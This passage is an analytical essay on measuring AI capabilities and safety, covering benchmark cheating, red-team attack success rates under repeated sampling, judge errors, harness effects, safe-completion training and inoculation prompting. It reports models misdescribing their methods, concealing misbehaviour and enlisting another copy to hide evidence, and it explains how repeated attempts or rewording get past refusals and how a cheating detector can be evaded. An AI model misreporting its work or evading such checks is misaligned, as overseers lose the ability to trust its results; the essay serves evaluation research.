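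But they did catch GPT-5.5 misdescribing its method. One problem was to work out how a plume of emissions spreads on an overcast night, using a set of coefficients named after Turner. GPT-5.5 said it had used them, but its program used a set named after Briggs. Someone who read only the explanation would have thought the model had followed the instructions.

### A user with a working answer

A programmer whose website is down may reasonably say she doesn't care whether an agent worked out the repair or found it in the project's public records, as long as it works. A repair that other people have used for months may even be safer than one the agent has just invented. Good programmers routinely look things up, and an agent that worked everything out from scratch would be slower and probably less reliable.

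This claim is right about the repair. But an evaluator, like the company with the practice tax forms, wants to know how well the system will do on the next problem.

In the particle physics test, for instance, a physicist can already read the predictions in the published paper. She wants an analysis that reproduces them so that she can apply it to a new theory, for which the paper has no numbers. If the agent has copied the histogram, she has gained nothing. Likewise, the projects in SWE-bench Verified have already fixed the bugs used in the test, and there will be no existing fix to copy when they find a new one.

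A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose system A can solve 60% of problems by itself and system B can solve 40%. When a system can't solve a problem, it looks for the answer, and both are equally good at finding one.

| Share of the unsolved problems with an answer to find | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Half | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
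| Nine in ten | 96% | 94% | 2 points |

If nine in ten answers are available during the test, the two systems look almost equal. A buyer who needs new problems solved would then see little reason to pay more for A, even though A would solve 50% more of them than the other system. A buyer whose staff mostly ask questions that a manual answers could sensibly choose the cheaper system. The objection therefore has some force even as a claim about future work, provided that as many of the answers can be found in that work as in the test.

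The answer the user has now is also a risk if she can't check it. In AcquaBench, a wrong plant lowered the models' scores by 7 to 8 points compared with no plant. The models' readiness to rely on a source, which helped them under GOLD, hurt them under SHAM. The programmer can see whether her website is working again, but someone who asks who wrote a screenplay may never discover a mistake.

Looking things up is therefore not a fault in itself. Even under CLEAN, the models in AcquaBench had to find the answer in passages someone else had written. CLEAN and GOLD differ in which sources the designers authorised. A reasonable rule is to authorise exactly the sources the system will have when it does the real work. A test of web research should allow web searches but not the test's own answer key. For a programming task, the rule might exclude anything written after someone reported the fault,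 because a programmer working before version 4.1 came out could not have read its release notes.

Before she runs the test, an evaluator should state the rule and how she will score runs that break it. Otherwise she can choose whichever rule gives the result she likes, and METR's three figures show how much freedom that would give her. Even a published rule doesn't guarantee a usable score. METR followed its standard rule for cheating, but so many runs broke it that METR didn't trust the result.

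Information that a model is allowed to use can still undermine the claim an evaluator wants to make. Ran and colleagues gave models 670 multiple-choice questions from an existing test, then asked the same questions without the options. Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the right option 94.5% of the time, but when it had to calculate the answer, it came within 5% of the correct value on only 60.0% of the questions.

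Guessing explains little of this difference. With four options, the usual correction for a score p is

(p − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4)

which reduces 94.5% to 92.7%. Even when the researchers accepted calculated answers up to 20% off, the gap was 30.8 points. Some of the test's official answers were wrong, but after the researchers removed the affected questions, the models still had gaps of 12 to 27 points. The responses suggest why. A model would often calculate a value that was far off and then pick the nearest option. It broke no rule, since the test had supplied the options, but a high score was still poor evidence that it could calculate.

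### What a transcript can miss

To enforce a rule about sources, an evaluator has to find out which ones a system used. METR searches its transcripts with language models and keywords, and people also look for suspicious runs. Several reviewers then check the suspicious runs before METR changes a score. This process is slow, but automatic checks make too many mistakes to rely on alone.

Suppose that 60 of 1,000 runs contain fabricated results. A judge model catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 54 fabricated runs and 47 honest ones, so nearly half of the flagged runs are honest. Human reviewers can clear those, but they won't see the 6 fabricated runs the judge missed unless they also read some unflagged runs.

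Luo and Peng show how a detector can fail when a system finds an answer in an unexpected way. Their detector looks for a single source that contains both the words of the question and the model's answer. They measured how often it scores a found answer higher than one the system worked out, using random pairs of the two. It did so 93% to 97% of the time when a single sentence revealed the answer, compared with 50% for a detector that guesses at random.

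The researchers then split the answer between two sources. For a question about who a film was dedicated to, one source gave a code instead of a name, and another said that the code stood for Sam Phillips. On 36 such questions, the two models still scored 11.8 and 14.6 points higher when the planted answer was correct than when it was wrong. But the detector's figures fell to 38% and 14%, meaning that it now usually rated the honest answers as more suspicious.

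A model may use a remembered answer without leaving any trace that it did. OpenAI learned where "edit_only" came from because GPT-5.2 happened to mention it in its reasoning. If the model had used the setting without comment, its choice would have looked like a lucky guess. The scan by Ran and colleagues searched the wording of responses, so it could also miss fabrications that left no sign there.

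A system may also hide what it has done. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour, and that in incidents OpenAI described, it tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. If METR missed any cheating, even the 11.3-hour figure may include passes that the model didn't earn. METR found it reassuring that so much of the misbehaviour was easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection.

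Transcripts could also show less cheating because the same model was given different instructions. METR believes that the prompts in a harness and the exact wording of a task affect how often a model cheats.

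## Do the number of attempts and the setup change what a result shows?

Even when a model never cheats, its score depends on how many attempts it gets and on the software and people around it. The effect of attempts is clearest in red teaming, where testers often report a single percentage for how easily a model misbehaves. That percentage can triple because the testers made more attempts.

### What an attack success rate estimates

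An attack success rate is the share of harmful goals for which a red-team test got the model to give the harmful reply, as decided by a judge. If testers start with 100 goals and the judge counts 40 as met, the rate is 40%. Because the rate is a share of goals rather than attacks, testers may have made hundreds of attempts at each goal and needed only one to work.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the rate as an estimate of the probability that the testers' procedure would obtain an actually harmful reply for a goal drawn at random from all the goals they care about. To define this probability, the testers have to specify which replies count as harmful, which goals they care about, what resources the tester has, and how the results of many attempts combine into one verdict per goal.

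Two rates are comparable if they are meant to measure comparable quantities and each does so accurately. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug survive, compared with 40% on the old one. That is impressive if both figures are for three years. If the new drug's figure is for two years and the old drug's is for three, the comparison shows very little, and adding more patients wouldn't help.

The choice of requests can also make a rate misleading. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten requests about political activities and found only one where an answer would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. A model that answered all ten would look very unsafe, even though it might have violated the policy only once.

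### One reply or the best of 392

Huang and colleagues compared their own red-teaming method with an established one on Meta's 2023 model Llama 2. Their method had a success rate of 0.89 and the other 0.31, so they concluded that theirs was more effective. But for their own method they collected 392 replies to each request, used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, and judged whether that reply was harmful. For the established method they judged only one reply to each request.

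Suppose that each reply has only a 1% chance of being harmful. The chance that all 392 are harmless is 0.99 multiplied by itself 392 times, so the chance of at least one harmful reply is

1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

This assumes that the replies are independent and that the scoring model finds the harmful one. The second assumption seems to make little difference, since Chouldechova and colleagues found in their experiments that a scoring model that always picked correctly would have raised the rate only modestly.

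An evaluator can't convert a one-reply success rate into a best-of-392 rate without knowing how the successes are spread over the goals. The table shows three imaginary methods.

| Replies per goal | Always works on 20% of goals, never on the rest | Works 20% of the time on every goal | Works 1% of the time on every goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 10 | 20% | 89% | 10% |
| 50 | 20% | Almost 100% | 39% |
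| 392 | 20% | Almost 100% | 98% |

The first two methods perform equally well with one reply but very differently with ten. The third method seems useless with only a few replies, but it outperforms the first method well before the fiftieth.

Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they repeated part of the study. Settings that made Llama 2's replies more varied mostly left the rate of harmful replies on a single try at about 20%, but they raised the share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 49 tries. Many requests that previously had almost no chance of getting a harmful reply now had a small chance on each try, which added up to a large chance over 49 tries.

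They also checked how far repetition alone would go. Chu and colleagues had reported a rate of 31% for another version of Llama 2 when they sent their 160 requests unaltered and judged one reply to each. With 50 replies to each request, the rate was 83%. The best of the 17 elaborate methods in Chu and colleagues' study had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts. The two teams used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a new method should at least have to beat mere repetition. (These are old models, and the percentages say nothing about current ones. The arithmetic does carry over.)

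Both ways of counting can be right, depending on what a company is worried about. The best of 392 replies is closer to the risk from someone who will keep trying and can recognise a useful reply. A company concerned with what a customer sees after asking once should judge a single reply.

### When the judge makes mistakes

So far the judge has been perfect. A real one misses some harmful replies and flags some harmless ones. Let a be the true share of harmful replies. The true positive rate, TPR, is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless replies that it flags. With one reply per goal, the rate that testers should expect to report is

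expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

The first term counts the harmful replies that the judge catches and the second the harmless ones it flags by mistake.

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems are equally unsafe, with a = 0.5, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's replies. One system still gets an expected rate of 0.60 and the other 0.46. For 100 replies from each, only these counts fit the figures:

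| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful replies that the judge flags | 45 | 38 |
| Harmless replies that the judge flags | 15 | 8 |
| Correct verdicts | 80 | 80 |
| Reported rate | 60% | 46% |

A judge's overall accuracy therefore isn't enough to make a comparison fair, even if it is the same for both systems. An evaluator needs both error rates for each system, which means having people check a sample of each system's replies. She can then turn the formula round:

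a = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the first system and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the second.

Claude 2.1, an early Anthropic model, had a distinctive style of harmless reply that two kinds of judge often mistook for harmful. This rarely happened with other models. A judge could in principle have classified these replies correctly from the words alone, but knowing which model wrote them helped the researchers see where to look for the judges' mistakes.

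Repeated attempts make false positives much worse. Suppose a system never gives a harmful reply, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If the testers collect 392 replies for each goal and count the goal as met when the judge flags any of them, they will report that about 98% of goals were met. The judge probably makes the same mistake about similar replies, so the reported figure would be lower, but nobody could tell it from a real success rate without reading the replies.

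### What one harmful reply proves

A defender of the output-only view may think the number of attempts and the setup are irrelevant. If a model has written usable instructions for something terrible even once, it can do so, and anyone who has the text can use it, whether it was the first reply or the 392nd.

Testers often use red teaming to find examples of problems that nobody had thought of, and one example may be enough reason to fix something. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism. Someone only has to check that the model's reply is harmful, since a judge's false positive isn't evidence of a problem.

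The same reply is much weaker evidence of how often the system would do it again. Suppose an evaluator knows that a system gives harmful replies to a certain request either 1% or 10% of the time. A harmful first reply is ten times as likely if the rate is 10%. But if a tester hands her the same text as a harmful example from 392 replies, without saying how many others were harmful, she learns almost nothing about the rate. At least one harmful reply would turn up with 98% probability at the 1% rate, and almost certainly at the 10% rate.

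A search that finds nothing proves less than one that finds something. If all 392 replies in a test are harmless, the true rate of harmful replies could still be as high as 0.76%, because at that rate a tester would have a 5% chance of seeing none. A million such requests would then produce about 7,600 harmful replies.

### Two problems solved, or five

Benchmarks of ability raise the same question, except that extra attempts make a model look better rather than worse. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that nobody had settled by August 2026. Bloom picked those he thought most interesting and difficult. A model gets one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

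GPT-6 Astra, in a version that OpenAI had not yet released, settled two of the 68, or 3%. Four other models settled none. The researchers then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets or a different agent setup, and it settled five:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success | In the official score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | Yes |
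| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 | No |

Problem 1, which Erdős dated to 1931, concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. It asks how small the largest number in such a set can be. Astra refuted Erdős's conjecture during the official run, and the disproof passed the checker. But OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the researchers had tracked its spending using an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. The disproof had actually cost $405, so they removed it from the score.

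The disproof cost $405, but as mathematics it is as good as one that cost $299. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the extra solutions for this reason, but says they are not a benchmark score. The score estimates what a model does with one attempt and $300, and the disproof exceeded that budget. The correction was also imperfect, because Astra could see an incorrect display of its remaining budget and might have worked differently with a correct one.

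The five solutions cost over $220,000 in computing across all attempts, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run. That is over $44,000 per problem solved overall and about $10,000 per problem solved in the official run, although some of the extra money was spent solving the same problems again. A reader told only "five out of 68" would probably assume a much lower cost.

Repeated attempts will get past a weak safeguard, but they did not settle most of the problems. Of the 63 problems that Astra never settled, 56 got between two and five completed attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. But these are few attempts per problem, and three failures in a row are compatible, by the same 5% standard as before, with a success rate as high as 63% per attempt.

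A mathematician can reasonably care about the best of many attempts, because Lean tells her which one to keep. Where there is no such checker, extra attempts are worth less. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, an evaluation on an earlier set of very hard problems, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 in each of two runs, but not the same six, and eight in at least one run. The combined figure of 17% describes a user who can tell which of two conflicting answers is right. If she could do that, she might not need the model. (The runs also used different software, so the combined figure mixes a second attempt with a second setup.)

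Others have since worked on the 68 conjectures, and 17 had solutions by the end of October 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Epoch AI, 2026) records whether each solution came from an official run, one of Epoch AI's extra attempts or somebody else. The dates also matter, because a model trained after a proof appeared may reproduce it from its training data.

### Who found the enzyme?

Epoch's benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, is partly a response to a complaint by the mathematician Terence Tao. In a lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom cite, he said that people announce AI's successes in mathematics but not its failures, and often leave out what an attempt cost and how much human experts steered it. Nobody guides a model during an attempt at the benchmark's problems. People chose the problems and checked the formal statements beforehand, but this preparation was the same for every model.

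A dispute in biology shows what happens without such conditions. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a tool for editing genes. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 agents searched a database of DNA for 21 hours and picked out 20 genes for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed a string of short repeats beside the gene for a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does.

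Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he had been studying the same system for four years and had told Claude about it. *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, reprinted from The New York Times) reports that he had shared drafts of his dissertation and of an unpublished manuscript with Claude while using it in his work. He worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists could not read those transcripts.

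Much of the announcement can be checked without settling who is right. Anyone with the DNA sequences can look for the repeats, and further experiments will show what the system does. Whether the find was new depends on other people's work. According to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme and claims only to have found the pattern of repeats beside it. Mestre says his group noticed the pattern more than a year earlier. Anthropic says it knows of no earlier publication describing the system. Both statements can be true because Mestre's group had not published.

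But Anthropic also offered the find as evidence of what Claude can do, and that claim depends on how the find was made. If a description of the system was in the agents' training data, finding it again would show an ability to recall or search. If the scientists steered the agents towards it, the scientists would deserve some of the credit. They gave the agents an enzyme family to look for and five examples of it, but they have not published the exact prompts. One biologist might say that choosing the family was half the work, and another that any competent supervisor gives a student that much help.

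Mestre's evidence is circumstantial. The systems are rare and their repeats are hard to tell from random DNA, so he doubts that the agents could have found them so fast. The agents also used data from a 2022 experiment that his group had analysed and discussed with Claude. He admits that coincidences happen and that people in the field do similar things. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says a team at Stanford independently described a similar but distinct system. If so, several groups were looking in the same area, which makes a coincidence easier to believe.

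Even if Anthropic's denial is true, information about the enzymes could have reached a model without anyone misusing a private conversation. Mestre is a co-inventor on a 2023 patent filing that covers the enzymes, and patent offices usually publish applications after about 18 months. The filing may not have mentioned the repeats, however.

The prompts and transcripts would show whether anyone steered the agents, but they might not reveal whether a model was recalling something from its training. A better test would rerun the search with a model trained before Mestre had shared anything relevant. Even if that run succeeded, readers would have one discovery without knowing how many similar searches had found nothing.

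### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores better by using fewer moves. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, tested Astra on the same games with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, September 2026) reported top scores of 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

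In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write down. In the Provider Adapter harness, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation grows too long the software condenses it so that the model can reuse its earlier work. ARC Prize ran Astra in both at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

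| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline scores come from different effort levels. At maximum effort, Astra scored 36 points higher in the second harness than in the first. The harness mattered more than effort did, because Astra with no extra reasoning in the second harness easily beat Astra at full effort in the first. At maximum effort, the runs in the second harness cost about $17,000, compared with $26,000 in the first.

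OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official software discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept having to work out the game again. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, as its own products do, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that a test should use the settings customers use. The company benefits from higher scores, but a person who forgot her reasoning after each move would also do badly at these games.

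ARC Prize argues that the Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, so a difference in scores is more likely to reflect a difference between models. It also thinks that a truly general AI should be able to cope with that interface. It now publishes both scores because the Standard score is for comparing models under equal conditions, while the other is closer to what a customer would get from Astra.

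If Astra won a game with the same moves in both harnesses, it would deserve the same credit. The win in the Standard harness would be better evidence that Astra can manage with its own notes. Neither win would be much evidence of how Astra would do in a third harness, where it could write and run programs. ARC Prize also tested that setup, and Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planners. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

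Comparing scores from different harnesses is a mistake. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. That is still a large improvement over Sol, but about 37 points of the reported gap came from the change of harness.

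### Two services, one model name

A customer who reads a test result usually knows the model only by its name. The model's replies depend on its trained weights (the numbers that make up the model itself), instructions the user doesn't see, filters that block some requests or replies, and settings that control how random the replies are. A company can change any of these and keep the name. Two services that sell access to the same model can also use different instructions, filters and settings.

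A hospital might want to use a model through service B after reading a safety report based on service A. An evaluator could check whether the report's findings apply to service B by sending the same 100 harmful requests to both services, with the same visible instructions and settings. She should send each request to both services at the same time, or she might mistake a change over time for a difference between the services. The same judges should grade all the replies without knowing which service they came from.

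Suppose each service gets 100 requests, and the judges find 40 harmful replies from A and 15 from B. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, so the two services probably behave differently on these requests. If both report the same version number, the hospital has learned that matching version numbers don't guarantee the same behaviour.

The evaluator still doesn't know what caused the gap. The weights might differ, or one service might add a sentence of instructions or a stricter filter, and these can look alike from outside. She also doesn't know how common such gaps are, because she tested one model name on one day with requests that may be unlike the hospital's. Replies to the same request can vary too, so she should repeat each request several times before drawing any conclusion about it.

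Grading the outputs here poses no problem for the output-only view. The hospital would be wrong to assume that a rate measured on service A applies to any service with the same model name. It needs to test service B with the instructions and filters its patients will encounter, and to test again when the service changes them.

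## Is a harmful reply equally harmful whatever was asked?

To compare the two services, the hospital's evaluator needs judges who can recognise a harmful reply. The judges could read only the reply, or also the request that prompted it. Developers face the same choice when they train a model to be safe. OpenAI used to train its models mainly to recognise requests they should refuse. Since GPT-5, it has focused on whether the reply itself is safe, an approach it calls "safe completion".

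### Two wordings of one request

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) illustrates the weakness of the older approach with two requests to o3, a model that OpenAI had trained to refuse. Both asked for the same technical details about igniting a firework material from a distance. The model answered in full when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when it sounded slightly more suspicious, so someone with bad intentions only had to find the right wording.

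The older approach works especially badly for dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and dangerous uses. A student and a poisoner might both ask how a toxin works. If the model can only comply or refuse, it has to either refuse the student or give the poisoner a full answer.

Safe completion adds options between a full answer and a flat refusal. The model can give general information without the details that would make harm easier, or it can decline and suggest something safer. For instance, it may describe common methods of car theft, but only in broad terms. OpenAI's test for illegal activities is whether the reply would make it materially easier to do harm.

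### Helpfulness times safety

OpenAI first trains the model on examples of good replies. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. One reward model scores how helpful a reply is, from 0 to 1, and another scores how safe it is, also from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety. A reply can earn a high h by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a useful alternative. The table applies the formula to five replies with invented scores.

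| Reply to a dual-use request | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation with one detail too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| General explanation | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Refusal with a useful alternative | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

If OpenAI added the scores instead of multiplying them, the complete instructions would get 1.0 and the bare refusal 1.1, so training would hardly favour the refusal. With multiplication, a reply with a safety score of 0 gets 0 overall, however helpful it is.

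### Where the request still counts

Both reward models take the request as well as the reply as input. They need the request because "Yes, you can drink that" is a fine answer about tap water and a terrible one about antifreeze. A defender of the output-only view can accept this by counting the question as part of the text she judges, as she could with "Malik is quite tall".

She finds another of OpenAI's rules harder to accept. If a user says he wants to blow up a building, the model should politely refuse to help, even if he asks only for general information that the policy otherwise allows. The information means the same thing whether or not he has announced his plan.

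The rule makes sense if the aim is to reduce expected harm. Let m be the share of people sending a certain message who intend harm, u the amount by which the reply raises their chance of succeeding, and D the damage if they succeed. For each person who gets the reply,

expected added harm = m × u × D

Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a neutral question intends harm, compared with 1 in 2 people who announce a violent plan. If u and D are the same for both groups, the same reply does 500 times as much expected harm in the second group. The argument that identical texts have identical effects depends on the reader and situation being the same, but an announced plan is evidence about the reader.

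A careful criminal will not announce his plan, so the rule about stated intent can only stop people who are careless or impulsive enough to reveal theirs. The careful criminal will still get only general information, because the model should withhold dangerous details from everyone.

### Does safe completion work?

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair differed only in their safety training. The other pair, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, differed in many other ways too. They gave the models about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use, collected four replies to each, and had a judge model grade the replies.

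In the controlled pair, safe completion made replies to dual-use requests safer and left safety about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 on all three kinds of request, by 9 percentage points on dual-use ones and 10 on malicious ones.

Safe replies to malicious requests also became more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale in the controlled pair. Part of this gain comes from the scale, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and safety education 2. A model can therefore gain a point by adding a few sentences of advice to its refusal.

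Human reviewers also compared the models on 2,000 prompts, without knowing which model had written which reply and without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| | Controlled pair, refusal training | Controlled pair, safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which the reply was more helpful | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence about the method itself. It suggests that safe completion makes replies much more helpful and at least as safe, though the three-point gain in safety is small.

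GPT-5 Thinking's remaining unsafe replies were also less dangerous than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a judge rated 14.7% of its unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. An attack success rate would not show this improvement, because it counts a vague hint and a complete recipe equally if a judge calls both harmful.

### OpenAI's later policies

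OpenAI has kept the approach but now pays more attention to who is asking. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says some kinds of harmful instruction "require refusal or safe completion". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the rate of safe completions as the main measure in its tests with difficult conversations. For agents, OpenAI checks the safety of the model's actions as well as its final message.

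Some of these tests use conversations about violence or self-harm that reveal a harmful intention only when read as a whole. A judge who saw only the last reply could easily miss the problem. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, for instance on eating disorders and sexual content, so a reply that is acceptable for an adult may not be for a teenager.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra can be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high risk, and refuse a broader range of their dual-use requests. Two people could therefore send Astra the same words and get different treatment. This is reasonable if the flags are accurate, but a researcher OpenAI wrongly flags will lose access to information that others can get.

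Refusals haven't disappeared either. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, in one test, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, when OpenAI found that its later GPT-6.2 models were easier to trick, it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

### What the reply adds

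In the formula for expected harm, u is the asker's chance of success with the reply minus their chance without it. A reply that repeats the first page of web search results may add almost nothing to that chance, even if it looks alarming. It can still add something by saving time, combining scattered facts or correcting a mistake.

An earlier version of the Model Spec took account of where information came from. According to thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the model could transform some restricted content, such as sensitive personal data, if the user had supplied it. So the model could translate a letter the user pasted in, including someone's home address, but it shouldn't have revealed the same address to a user who would be learning it from the model.

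The policy did not, however, allow the model to produce sexual content involving minors, even as a transformation of the user's own text. Here the policy came close to the output-only view.

Suppose evaluators judge replies by what they add, and two companies' models give out the same dangerous instructions. Each company can truthfully say that its model adds nothing, because people could get the instructions from the other model. But if both companies withheld them, nobody could get them from a model. Evaluators therefore have to decide what to compare a reply with, and whatever is available now may be a poor choice.

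### A laboratory trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured how much language models as a group added to other sources. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the other 76 people had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The companies' safety classifiers, which might have blocked some replies, were off.

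The participants worked in a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours each. They attempted five tasks that together imitate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus they made was harmless and carried a fluorescent protein. They received training only in safety and in how to use language models. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

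The main outcome was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With two more successes, the group with models would have had the higher rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

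The trial was too small for tasks this difficult. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rate they saw without models, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

Suppose someone initially thinks it equally likely that models double the odds or make no difference. A trial like this would show no significant difference 64% of the time if models double the odds, and about 95% of the time if they make no difference. Learning only that the trial showed no significant difference should lower her confidence that models double the odds from 50% to about 40%.

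The other results suggest that models helped a little. In growing cells, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days earlier. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A combined analysis of the tasks estimated that models multiply the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the results, and the interval is consistent with models having no effect.

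Reading the models' replies would not have been enough to predict the participants' results. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but people who used the models more were no more successful at growing them. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. For assembling DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with models placed their first orders sooner but were no more likely to order the right things. An expert might have noticed the mistakes, so the same reply could be more useful to an expert than to a novice.

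The trial shows that a model can score well on biology tests without making novices much better in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that models are safe. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, so the trial didn't measure how many could have carried out a whole project on their own. Hong and colleagues also warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. Models have improved a great deal since mid-2025, and people may have become better at using them.

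### The same replies as training data

Developers also train models on texts that models have written. A reply can then do harm by teaching the next model a bad habit, even if no user ever reads it. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that developers can often prevent this by changing the request and leaving the reply as it is. The method has four steps:

1. Collect training examples, each with a request and a reply. The replies show a trait the developer wants and one she doesn't.
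2. Add an instruction to each request that asks for the unwanted trait. Don't change the replies.
3. Train the model on these examples in the usual way.
4. Remove the instruction and use the model normally.

When the instructions used in training ask for bad behaviour, the trained model usually shows less of it once those instructions are removed.

In one experiment, the researchers took arithmetic problems in English and had a model write answers in Spanish, entirely in capital letters. They used these answers to train three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each with a different instruction. Then they gave all three copies new requests and told them only to be helpful and concise:

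| Instruction during training | Replies in English capitals | Replies in ordinary Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

None of the training answers was in English or in ordinary Spanish. The copy trained with the neutral instruction learned both habits, while each of the others mostly learned only the habit its instruction hadn't mentioned. All three trained on the same answers, so what they learned depended on the request that came with them. The method is sensitive to wording, though. The 75% fell to 35% when the test instruction didn't mention being concise.

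### Why asking for a trait suppresses it

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the unwanted trait less surprising. Training adjusts a model to reduce a loss, which for each example is

loss = −ln P(reply | request)

The less likely the model was to give the reply, the larger the loss and the more training tends to change the model. Suppose the model would answer an English question in Spanish one time in 1,000, but nine times in ten if told to speak Spanish. The choice of Spanish then adds about 6.9 to the loss without the instruction and about 0.1 with it. With the instruction, training has little to correct about the language, so it mostly changes the model's use of capitals.

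Other experiments support this explanation. An irrelevant instruction doesn't work. But after the researchers trained a model to speak Spanish whenever it was told "You are Bob", that sentence worked about as well as an instruction to speak Spanish. The effect was weaker in a similar experiment with "Alice" and capital letters, so the explanation is probably incomplete.

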